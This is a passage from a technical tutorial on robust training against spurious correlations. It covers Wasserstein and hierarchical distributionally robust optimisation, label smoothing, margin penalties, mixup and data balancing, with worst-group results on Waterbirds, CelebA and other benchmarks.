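$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'}\bigl[\ell(\theta;(x',y_i))-\lambda\,c(x',x_i)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

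Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement, and an example moves only if the move raises its loss by more than the total penalty.

The right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\lambda$. Any $Q$ in the set can be reached by a plan whose average moving cost is at most $\rho$. Under this plan, the expected loss under $Q$ equals the average of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the moving cost, plus $\lambda$ times the average moving cost. The first term is at most the average of the maxima in the formula, and the second is at most $\lambda\rho$. Sinha and colleagues prove that the smallest of these bounds is exact when the loss and the cost are continuous.

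### Linear classifiers: a penalty on the weights

The inner search has a simple solution for a linear classifier with weights $w$, labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and logistic loss, when the cost is the distance $\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Moving an example by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $d\lVert w\rVert_*$, where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the *dual norm*, the largest value of $w\cdot x$ over all $x$ of length 1. The logistic loss changes by at most as much as the score, so it rises by no more than the same amount.

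If $\lambda\ge\lVert w\rVert_*$, no move is worth its price, and each example keeps its original loss. If $\lambda$ is smaller, a long enough move makes the bracket as large as one likes, because the slope of the loss approaches 1 for badly misclassified examples. The best $\lambda$ is therefore $\lVert w\rVert_*$, and the robust problem becomes

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\bigr)+\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_* .$$

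This is ordinary regularised logistic regression. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) shows that many classical regularised models arise in this way when labels cannot change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the radius as the regularisation weight and the dual of the transport norm as the regulariser. The penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$ if input changes are measured by Euclidean distance, and the sum of the absolute weights if they are measured by the largest change in any one feature.

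Such a penalty can increase a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In the earlier toy example, with a background feature of ±3 and a bird feature of ±1, weights of 0.3 on the background and 0.1 on the bird give every training image the same score as a weight of 1 on the bird alone. The two classifiers therefore have the same mean loss, but their weight vectors have Euclidean lengths of 0.32 and 1. The first classifier, which relies mainly on the background, thus has the lower robust objective at every positive radius.

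Something similar holds for more complex models when the radius is small. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove for a broad class of losses that Wasserstein DRO is asymptotically equivalent to adding a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient. This penalises the model for being sensitive to its inputs, without distinguishing sensitivity to the bird from sensitivity to the background.

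### Deep networks: training on perturbed inputs

With a deep network, the problem for a given radius is intractable. Sinha and colleagues fix $\lambda$ instead and accept whatever radius results. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Draw a training example $(x,y)$.
2. Starting from $x$, use gradient ascent to find an input $x'$ that makes $\ell(\theta;(x',y))-\lambda\,c(x',x)$ large.
3. Update the network by gradient descent on the loss at $(x',y)$.

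When the move is small and the cost is squared distance, the second operation shifts the input by about $g/(2\lambda)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Examples near the decision boundary tend to have larger gradients than examples the model gets confidently right, so they move further. The average moving cost after training is the radius the network trained against, and doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to roughly a quarter. Ordinary adversarial training is closely related, but it lets every example move by up to the same maximum distance.

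If the loss is smooth in the input and $\lambda$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single maximum that gradient ascent finds quickly. The procedure then converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as with ERM. The theory requires smooth activation functions, since finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

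Sinha and colleagues promise robustness only to small or moderate perturbations, and replacing an image's background is not a small change. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) argues more generally that a large penalty simplifies the inner problem only by penalising substantial perturbations too heavily, which weakens the adversary. It begins to develop a theory for smaller penalties, where the inner problem is no longer concave.

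### Why pixel distance is the wrong cost

Suppose the bird covers 20% of a photograph and the background 80%, and replacing either one changes a typical pixel in that region by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the transport cost is squared pixel distance, it is four times as large for replacing the background as for replacing the bird.

In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the backgrounds don't match the bird, compared with half in the test set. Turning the training distribution into the test distribution requires replacing the background in 45% of the photographs. Replacing a background moves a photograph four times as far as replacing the bird, so the average distance is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 bird replacements per photograph. A Wasserstein set with that radius therefore also contains distributions in which every photograph shows a different bird under its old label, and no classifier can do well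 on those. The set also includes distributions with noise of 0.18 in every pixel value of every photograph.

Changes in group proportions are also a problem for Wasserstein sets. If labels are fixed, moving examples can't change the share of waterbirds, which is 23% in the training set. An equal mixture of the four groups is 50% waterbirds, so it lies outside the Wasserstein set at every radius. Group DRO's set includes that mixture.

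Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training in pixel space can make networks rely more on backgrounds. Their theory concerns linear regression with Gaussian data. Suppose the attacker's perturbation is limited in Euclidean norm. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. If it also uses spurious features, the attacker must spread the perturbation across both, so the model benefits from relying on both. If the limit is instead on the largest change in any feature, the attacker can perturb the spurious features without perturbing the core features any less. Reliance on spurious features then rises only if their scale is larger than that of the core features, as in the toy classifier.

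They then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, ten with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change to each image and ten with a limit on the largest pixel change. One test used ImageNet-9, which replaces the backgrounds of photographs in nine broad classes, to compare accuracy on new backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random ones. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten Euclidean models and five of the other ten. In the worst case they report, random backgrounds lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

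For Waterbirds, each network kept its features and received a newly trained final layer. The accuracy gap between photographs with matching and mismatched backgrounds grew for all ten Euclidean models and six of the other ten. The adversarial training used ImageNet, so this is evidence about the features such training produces, not a direct test of Wasserstein DRO on Waterbirds.

### Better costs

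A different transport cost can reverse the outcome in the toy example. If moving the background costs a tenth as much per unit as moving the bird, the penalty becomes $\rho\sqrt{(10w_{\text{background}})^2+w_{\text{bird}}^2}$. Among classifiers that give every training image a score of 1, the one with the lowest penalty now has weights of 0.03 on the background and 0.92 on the bird. Changing the background lowers its score only to 0.83, so it still classifies the image correctly.

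In practice, someone has to find out which features should be easy to move. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) learns this from data with several known sources, called environments. Its method, SAL, uses the transport cost $\sum_j a_j^2(x'_j-x_j)^2$ with weights $a_j\ge1$. It alternates between training the model on perturbed inputs and adjusting the weights to reduce both the average loss across environments and the largest difference between their losses. Features with a stable link to the label should end up with large weights, which make them harder to move, and unstable ones with small weights.

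In a small regression test, increasing the radius of a plain Wasserstein set shrank the coefficients of both the stable and unstable features. This made the errors more even across environments but left the average error much worse than ERM's. With SAL, increasing the radius shrank mainly the unstable feature's coefficient.

The gain was much smaller on coloured digits. The training data had 20,000 images from one environment and 500 from another, and the link between colour and label was reversed in the test data. ERM reached 8.5% accuracy, the plain Wasserstein set 48% and SAL 57%. Guessing gives 50%, so SAL had learned only a little about the digits, and the model trained with the plain set had learned nothing useful.

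Another option is to measure distance in a network's learned features. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) does this because the aim is to cover realistic shifts, which pixel distance represents poorly. If $z(x)$ is the input to the network's final layer, the cost is a distance between $z(x')$ and $z(x)$, or infinite if the labels differ. Two photographs of the same species in different poses may be far apart in pixels but close in these features.

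A network that relies on the background has background information in its features, but this transport cost does not assign lower values to changes in those directions. Changing the cost also leaves the problem of group proportions unsolved.

### The hierarchical set

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* combines feature-space distance with known groups. The outer level allows every mixture of the groups, as in group DRO. The inner level lets the contents of each group $g$ change within a radius $\varepsilon_g$:

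$$\mathcal{Q}=\Bigl\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gQ_g\ :\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Bigr\}.$$

The distance $W_\infty$ limits the largest move instead of the average one, so an example cannot move further because others move less. Setting every radius $\varepsilon_g$ to zero gives group DRO. Otherwise, the radius is $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which is larger for small groups because fewer examples give a less reliable estimate of a group's true distribution. The radius for waterbirds on land is 7.9 times the radius for landbirds on land.

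Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound lets the features move anywhere within the radius, even to points that no real photograph would produce. The paper argues that this makes little difference in practice but doesn't prove it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute its features $z$.
2. Take one gradient step that changes the features to increase the loss. If they end up more than $\varepsilon_g$ from $z$, move them back to that distance.
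3. Raise the group's weight according to the loss at the changed features, as in group DRO, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the network on that loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

The extra search involves only the final layer, so it needs far less computation than perturbing pixels. If the features are fixed and the loss is convex, the algorithm has the same convergence bound as group DRO.

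With two classes, the effect of the inner search has an exact formula. Let $m$ be an example's margin and $v$ the difference between the final layer's weights for the two classes. The largest cross-entropy loss within the radius is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon_g\lVert v\rVert)}\bigr),$$

so the method demands a larger margin from small groups. The term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ that Sagawa and colleagues add to group DRO depends on group size in the same way, but it is a constant, so it affects only the group weights.

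The margin formula also suggests why this method may keep working after reweighting has lost its effect. With frozen features, the reduction $\varepsilon_g\lVert v\rVert$ grows with the final layer's weights, so it keeps its influence as the margins grow, unlike a fixed example weight. If the features are trainable, however, the network could multiply them by ten and divide the final weights by ten, which would leave its predictions unchanged but cut the protection to a tenth. An L2 penalty on all the layers may limit this.

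### The shifted-minority test

Within each group, standard test sets contain much the same kinds of example as the training data, so they give little information about the inner level. The paper therefore made the smallest groups differ between training and test. In its version of Waterbirds, the training photographs of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl such as mallards, and the test photographs show only seabirds such as gulls and puffins. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test. In Colored MNIST, the images in one minority group are rotated by 90 degrees in the test.

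The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. All the methods use group labels. PDE starts training on a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the other examples.

| Method | Shifted Colored MNIST | Shifted Waterbirds | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 65.9% (74.0%) | 91.7% (94.9%) | 59.8% (92.4%) |
| LISA | 42.9% (59.8%) | 79.1% (94.2%) | 60.6% (92.1%) |
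| Last-layer retraining on training data | 28.0% (47.8%) | 89.2% (96.3%) | 50.3% (90.5%) |
| PDE | 65.3% (71.3%) | 84.4% (92.0%) | 56.3% (91.6%) |
| Hierarchical set | 71.8% (75.0%) | 93.7% (94.6%) | 72.1% (91.3%) |

The gain over group DRO is 12 points on CelebA but only 2 on Waterbirds. The CelebA figures come from a small sample, since relatively few blond men in the dataset wear glasses, and the reported spread between training runs doesn't capture the uncertainty from the small sample. Still, the drop for group DRO is striking, since it reached 89.3% on the ordinary CelebA test.

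On the ordinary test sets, the two methods perform about equally well. The hierarchical set reached 90.8% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO, and these differences are within the spread between runs. The inner level is therefore worth its extra parameter mainly when a small group is likely to look different in deployment than in training.

The paper also compared its method with a plain Wasserstein set, using the same feature-space cost and training settings. Across a wide range of radii, the plain set's worst-group accuracy on the shifted data stayed well below 93.7% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA. The paper attributes this to the plain set ignoring changes in group proportions and using one radius for all groups. The comparison changes both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects. Group DRO's 91.7% on the shifted Waterbirds data suggests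 that the proportions matter more there.

### Wasserstein sets around groups in tabular data

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) also place a Wasserstein set around each group's estimated distribution, but they limit the average distance moved and measure it in input space. Like Sinha and colleagues, they fix a penalty instead of a radius. At each iteration, their algorithm perturbs every training example with 100 steps of gradient ascent, updates the group weights from the resulting losses, and then updates the model.

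They tested it on the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data had equal numbers at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural distribution. The table shows means over ten runs, with all groups counting equally in the average.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Plain Wasserstein | 51.7% | 2.9% |
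| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Wasserstein set around each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The plain Wasserstein set did worse than ERM, and most of the improvement again came from using groups. The new method's further gain of 5 points over group DRO is less certain, because the standard deviations were 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method. The gap was wider in a second experiment, which varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. The new method's worst-group accuracy stayed at 60–63%, compared with about 40–45% for group DRO.

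Konti and colleagues report that the penalty hardly matters, because worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for values from 0.0001 to 8. At the low end, however, the number and size of the ascent steps probably limit how far the inputs move more than the penalty does, which could explain the result there. A developer who copies the penalty should therefore copy those settings as well.

### Choosing the radius

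Theorists often choose the radius to allow for sampling error, not for a shift between training and use. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that the distance between $N$ training examples and their true distribution shrinks like $N^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$ input features. With only ten features, halving the radius takes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as many examples. A radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is asymptotically optimal, even though the set is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably.

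A larger radius isn't always safer against such a shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that it can improve the guarantee when the data move in the worst-case direction, but notes that real shifts often move in other directions. Choosing the radius therefore requires validation data that differ from the training data in a relevant way. An ordinary validation set contains the same kinds of bird as the training set, so it gives little reason to choose a radius above zero.

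For the shifted-minority test, the hierarchical method creates such a difference from the training data alone:

1. Compute the features of all training examples and arrange them along a single line with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar examples close together.
2. Within each group, hold out the first fifth of the line, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out examples. Then do the same with the last fifth.
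3. Choose the $\varepsilon$ with the highest minority-group accuracy across the two splits.

The waterbirds at one end of the line mostly had long beaks and those at the other end mostly had short ones, so the splits imitate a change of species. Making the splits requires group labels for the training data but no examples of the future shift. But a fifth of the 56 waterbirds on land is only 11 photographs, so one extra error changes the accuracy on a split by 9 points. Trying eight values of $\varepsilon$, as the paper does, also takes 16 training runs.

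A few dozen real examples of the expected change, such as seabirds on land, would be a better guide if the developer can get them. A sensible approach is to start from group DRO with $\varepsilon=0$ and keep the smallest radius that clearly improves accuracy on these examples. The training features also limit how large the radius can usefully be. If two examples with different labels are closer together than the sum of their radii, some point lies within both radii, and no classifier can get both worst cases right. When this happens for many pairs, the radius is too large or the features don't separate the classes well enough.

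## Label smoothing and other changes to the loss function

*Label smoothing* leaves the inputs and the example weights alone and changes the labels. It moves a little of the target probability from the recorded class to the other classes. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target probability of class $k$ for an example with label $y$ is

$$t_k=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[k=y]+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

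With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the recorded label has a target probability of 0.95 and the other label 0.05. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the best prediction for the recorded label is 0.95 rather than 1. The score of the recorded label then exceeds the other score by log(0.95/0.05) = log 19 ≈ 2.94. The minimum loss is −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.20.

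The best gap for $K$ classes is $\log(1+K(1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. With 1,000 classes and the same $\alpha$ it is 9.1, so a smoothing strength copied from an ImageNet recipe caps the gap much more tightly on a two-class problem such as Waterbirds.

### What the cap does under a spurious correlation

Let $m$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the recorded label's score exceeds the other one. With two classes, the smoothed loss is

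$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,m,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a small linear penalty on the margin. The penalty is the same for every example, whichever group it belongs to. If the model gives the true label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.2, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.80 under ordinary training and 0.75 with smoothing. Waterbirds on land still make up 1.2% of the objective, and each one now pulls slightly less.

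The cap keeps the training losses from vanishing, but this helps group DRO less than it seems to. A network that can fit every example can also give each one a margin of 2.94, at which point every group has a loss of 0.20 and all the gradients are zero. For a linear model with linearly independent inputs, Zhai and colleagues' argument for squared loss also applies to the smoothed loss, so gradient descent reaches the same solution with any fixed positive weights.

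### When the cap can change the feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a reason why a cap might still matter. They consider tasks in which the real feature determines the label, as the bird does in a clear photograph. A model could reach zero loss on these tasks without the shortcut, but models trained in the ordinary way often use it. They attribute this to the preference for max-margin solutions, which requires every margin to exceed a threshold but lets some be much larger than others.

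In one simulation, each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 features: the real feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and had ten times the scale, and 298 noise features. Logistic regression classified all the training examples correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Overparameterisation can't explain this, because the model had fewer parameters than training examples.

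Requiring *equal* margins rules out this solution. In the earlier toy example, with a background feature of ±3 and a bird feature of ±1, the margin is $w_{\text{bird}}+3w_{\text{background}}$ when the two features match and $w_{\text{bird}}-3w_{\text{background}}$ when they don't. These are equal only if the background weight is zero. Puli and colleagues prove that the same holds in their simulated setting, which includes noise, as long as there are fewer features than examples.

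Their theorem covers label smoothing too, although it isn't one of the losses they propose. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum only if every margin is 2.94, and in their setting the only linear classifier that achieves this uses the real feature alone. But the result depends on several conditions:

- The training data must contain exceptions. If every background matches its bird, a classifier that uses both features also has equal margins.
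- The model must be unable to memorise the exceptions. Otherwise it can rely on the background and still bring every margin to 2.94.
- The real feature must be able to give every example the same margin. If some birds are hard to see, the background still helps the model reach the target on those photographs.
- Training must last long enough for the margins to reach the cap. A model stopped after one epoch may never get there.

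The effect of label smoothing also depends on the loss function. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, prove that in a linear model with squared loss and labels of ±1, smoothing only multiplies all the weights by $1-\alpha$, which leaves the decisions unchanged. Squared loss already pulls every margin towards a finite value, so smoothing isn't needed to stop margins from growing without limit.

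### Robustness to wrong labels

Hanselle and colleagues classify label smoothing as training on one altered distribution, not on the worst member of an ambiguity set. With two classes, however, it is very close to training on a worst case. Suppose an adversary may move up to 5% of each example's label probability to the other class. Moving a share $q$ raises the logistic loss by $qm$, where $m$ is the model's log-odds for the recorded label, so the adversary moves the full 5% whenever the model gives that label the higher probability. For those examples, the result is exactly the smoothed loss with $\alpha=0.1$.

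Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, build a whole family of losses from an adversary of this kind. For each example, the adversary chooses weights $p_k$ over the classes and pays a KL penalty for departing from equal weights. If $f_k$ is the score of class $k$, the loss without an extra margin term is

$$\max_{p}\Bigl\{\sum_k p_k(f_k-f_y)-\lambda\sum_k p_k\log(Kp_k)\Bigr\}=\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_k e^{(f_k-f_y)/\lambda}\Bigr).$$

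This loss has the same form as the tilted loss in KL-based DRO, but it sums over the classes of one example instead of the examples. With $\lambda=1$ it is ordinary cross-entropy minus the constant $\log K$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero it becomes a multiclass hinge loss, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a loss that tolerates uniformly random label errors. Zhu and colleagues also propose a version that adapts $\lambda$ to each example.

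A loss that tolerates wrong labels can disadvantage a minority group. With two classes and $\lambda=1$, an example with a margin of −4 has a gradient 55 times as large as one with a margin of +4. With $\lambda=10$, the ratio is only 1.5, which limits the influence of a mislabelled landbird and a misclassified waterbird on land to the same extent.

A Wasserstein set that assigns a finite distance to label changes, such as the one used by Ibrahim and colleagues, lets the adversary divide a fixed total amount of change among the examples. If the inputs stay fixed and 5% of the labels can flip, the adversary maximises the logistic loss by flipping the labels of the examples with the largest margins. This adds 0.05 times the average margin of those examples to the average loss, whereas label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ adds 0.05 times the average margin of all examples.

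None of these adversaries can change the mix of groups. Flipping the label of a landbird on land nominally creates a "waterbird on land", but the photograph still shows a landbird. The flips weaken the label's link to the background and to the bird in the same way. Every photograph also keeps its weight of $1/n$, so the real waterbirds on land count for no more than before.

### Evidence on worst-group accuracy

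Few studies appear to test label smoothing directly on worst-group accuracy under a spurious correlation. Hanselle and colleagues include it in their other experiments but not in those on Waterbirds. *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (2022) tests a related method on intensive-care patients and finds that it matched or beat the usual objectives for both sexes and three age groups, but those groups weren't chosen to expose a shortcut.

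The closest relatives with proper tests are penalties on scores or margins. *Spectral decoupling*, which *Gradient Starvation* (2020) introduced, replaces the usual penalty on a network's parameters with one on its output scores. With a single score whose sign gives the class, the loss per example is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 .$$

The penalty is meant to stop the network's progress on one feature from slowing its learning of the others. With $\lambda=0.017$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94, as it is with label smoothing of 0.1, but the penalty grows faster at larger margins. At a margin of 10, its slope is 0.17, compared with 0.05 for label smoothing.

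Puli and colleagues tested this penalty and three other losses that rise again once the margin is large enough. The logarithmic penalty adds $\lambda\log(1+m^2)$. The damped loss replaces $m$ with $m(1-\sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ is a chosen scale. This expression reaches its maximum of 0.278$T$ when the margin is about 1.28$T$. The paper gives 0.278$T$ as the margin, a difference that matters when choosing $T$. The reflected loss treats a margin above a threshold $u$ as if it were the same distance below $u$.

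Each cell of the table gives two worst-group accuracies. The first is for settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the second is for settings chosen without group labels, by validation accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
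| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Reflected loss | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

All four losses beat ERM on every dataset, and they are most useful when nobody has labelled the groups. These networks were overparameterised, so the losses can help even where the theorem gives no guarantee. However, the results come from only two runs per method, and each class had its own penalty settings, so some of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance. Just Train Twice also scored 13 points lower on Waterbirds here than in the experiments of Oh and colleagues. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned runs, Group DRO reached about 91% on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA, using group labels for every training example.

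This suggests that label smoothing may help, but its linear penalty is weaker at large margins than the quadratic one. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning may also have some of the same effect. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues' explanation is that large values of both keep the margins from growing.

### Smoothing some examples more than others

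Label smoothing can target a shortcut more directly if the amount of smoothing varies between examples. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) trains a model on known shortcuts, such as the word overlap between two sentences, and uses it to score how strongly each example exhibits the shortcut. It then softens the targets of higher-scoring examples more, and at the maximum score every label has the same probability.

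The method in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) works without specifying the shortcut. They train an ordinary model as a teacher and soften only the labels of examples on which its confidence exceeds 0.9. They move the removed probability to an extra dummy class, which they discard at prediction time. The first two epochs use the original labels.

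With BERT trained on MultiNLI, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.1% on HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 81.2%. The method from *Mind the Trade-off* did better on both, with 69.1% and 84.3%. Giving biased examples less weight reached 68.6% and 81.4%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, He and colleagues' method raised accuracy on two challenge sets by about 5 points each and ordinary accuracy by 2. Their comparison doesn't include uniform smoothing, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing which labels to soften.

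### Focal loss and mixup

*Focal loss* multiplies the cross-entropy of an example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. With $\gamma=2$, the factor is 0.49 at $p=0.3$ and 0.01 at $p=0.9$. This gives hard examples more relative weight without using group labels, much as KL or chi-square weights do, and it shares their weakness of also emphasising mislabelled examples. No finite margin minimises the loss, since it keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1.

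*Mixup* trains on blends of two examples, mixing both the inputs and the labels in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is drawn between 0 and 1. When a waterbird on water is blended with a landbird on land, the mixed background predicts the mixed label as well as the mixed bird does, so random pairing mostly preserves the background shortcut. Mixing only within a group also leaves each background attached to its label. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) compares its method with both of these approaches. Blending two waterbirds from different backgrounds would weaken the link between background and label, but requires knowing the backgrounds.

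Without group labels, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 69.1% for ERM, 71.6% for focal loss and 77.5% for mixup.

### Calibration and abstaining

Label smoothing lowers confidence, so it can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Hanselle and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on small images and tested it on corrupted versions. When they chose the smoothing strength on clean validation data, smoothing lowered ECE from 15.9 to 14.0 points, and the error rate went from 25.1% to 25.8%. Mixup had a lower ECE, at 10.7 points, and a lower error rate, at 23.0%. On a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, smoothing lowered ECE from 8.1 to 6.7 points under a shift in the type of conversation.

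Lowering confidence uniformly does little to correct a classifier's overconfidence on a minority group. The classifier from the first section has 97.3% average accuracy but only 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land. If smoothing lowers its confidence from 97% to 95% on every photograph and leaves its decisions unchanged, its overconfidence on waterbirds on land falls only from 37 to 35 points. Its overall ECE rises from 0.3 to 2.3 points, because it is now underconfident on most birds.

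Smoothing also makes it harder to decide when a model should abstain. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image models with different smoothing strengths and rejected each model's least confident predictions. Stronger smoothing made the confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed models could accept almost no images if the error rate on accepted images had to stay within 1%.

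Label smoothing did more damage on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. Without smoothing, 74 of the 1,148 accepted sketches were misclassified (6.4%), compared with 296 of 1,666 (17.8%) with $\alpha=0.1$ and 647 of 2,362 (27.4%) with $\alpha=0.3$. Confidently classifying a waterbird on land as a landbird is a similar error, though this experiment has no groups defined by a spurious attribute.

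They explain the effect by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Apart from a constant that is the same for all scores, smoothing lowers the highest score in proportion to $\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})$, where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than incorrect ones.

Their remedy is *logit normalisation*, which subtracts the mean from an example's scores, divides them by their $p$-norm and uses the largest result as the measure of confidence. It recovered most of the lost performance, but this version can't work with two classes. After centring, the two scores are $m/2$ and $-m/2$, where $m$ is the difference between them, and dividing by their norm gives every example the same confidence. For a two-class task like Waterbirds, it is safer to compare abstention with an unsmoothed model.

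### Choosing the strength and combining methods

A reasonable search for a two-class problem tries smoothing strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and perhaps 0.2, and selects the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Hanselle and colleagues started with values from 0.005 to 0.5 on their image task and kept only those up to 0.079, because stronger smoothing did more harm than good. For the preference task, they kept values from 0.045 to 0.231. For spectral decoupling, *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) searches $\lambda$ in factors of ten from 0.000001 to 0.1. It also tries a version that pulls the scores towards a separate target for each class, which has four settings to tune in a two-class task.

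Each smoothing or mixup strength needs its own stopping time. In a pilot with 25% wrong labels, Hanselle and colleagues found that the ranking of ERM, smoothing and mixup settings after 20 epochs was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180. Dropping the weakest runs early would have removed the ones that eventually did best. A long fixed schedule can also exaggerate a method's benefit, since mixup's gain of 7.2 points over ERM at 180 epochs was mostly due to ERM having trained past its best point.

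With group DRO, smoothing adds the same floor of 0.20 to every group's loss, so the floor gives no group an advantage. But very large margins can distort the group weights. A group with a margin of 10 on every example has a smoothed loss of 0.50, higher than the 0.46 of a group whose true labels all get a probability of 0.65. This is most likely when a developer adds smoothing to a model that is already overconfident. Computing the group weights from the unsmoothed loss avoids this distortion. Early stopping or a strong L2 penalty is still necessary.

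The closest test of such a combination is by Hanselle and colleagues, who used label smoothing with KL weights on individual examples. On the corrupted images, ECE was 15.8 points for ERM, 14.9 with smoothing, 13.7 with KL weights and 11.3 with both. The error rate was about 25% for all four, so the combination improved calibration but not accuracy.

*Temperature scaling*, which divides all the scores by one number after training, provides much of the same calibration benefit as smoothing. In the least-squares case, dividing the scores by $1-\alpha$ undoes the smoothing completely. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the examples in the same order of confidence, so it can't repair the harm that smoothing does to abstention. A developer who plans to rescale the scores should therefore use smoothing only if it raises worst-group accuracy on validation data.

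## Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

A more direct way to remedy a shortcut is to change the training data so that the background no longer predicts the bird. A developer can discard or resample examples and then train with the ordinary average loss, or train normally and then refit only the last layer on balanced data. These methods are simple and take little compute, so a robust objective is only worth using if it beats them.

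### Discarding and resampling

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) test four ways of balancing data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using either subsampling or resampling to balance either classes or groups. *Subsampling* discards examples at random before training until every class, or every group, is the size of the smallest one. *Resampling* keeps all the data but draws each batch so that the classes or groups are equally common on average. (Idrissi and colleagues call this "reweighting", and weighting the loss has the same effect on average.) The four methods work as follows on Waterbirds.

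| Method | Photographs kept | Share of waterbirds on land | Group labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class subsampling | 2,226 | 2.5% | None |
| Class resampling | 4,795 | 2.5% | None |
| Group subsampling | 224 | 25% | All examples |
| Group resampling | 4,795 | 25% | All examples |

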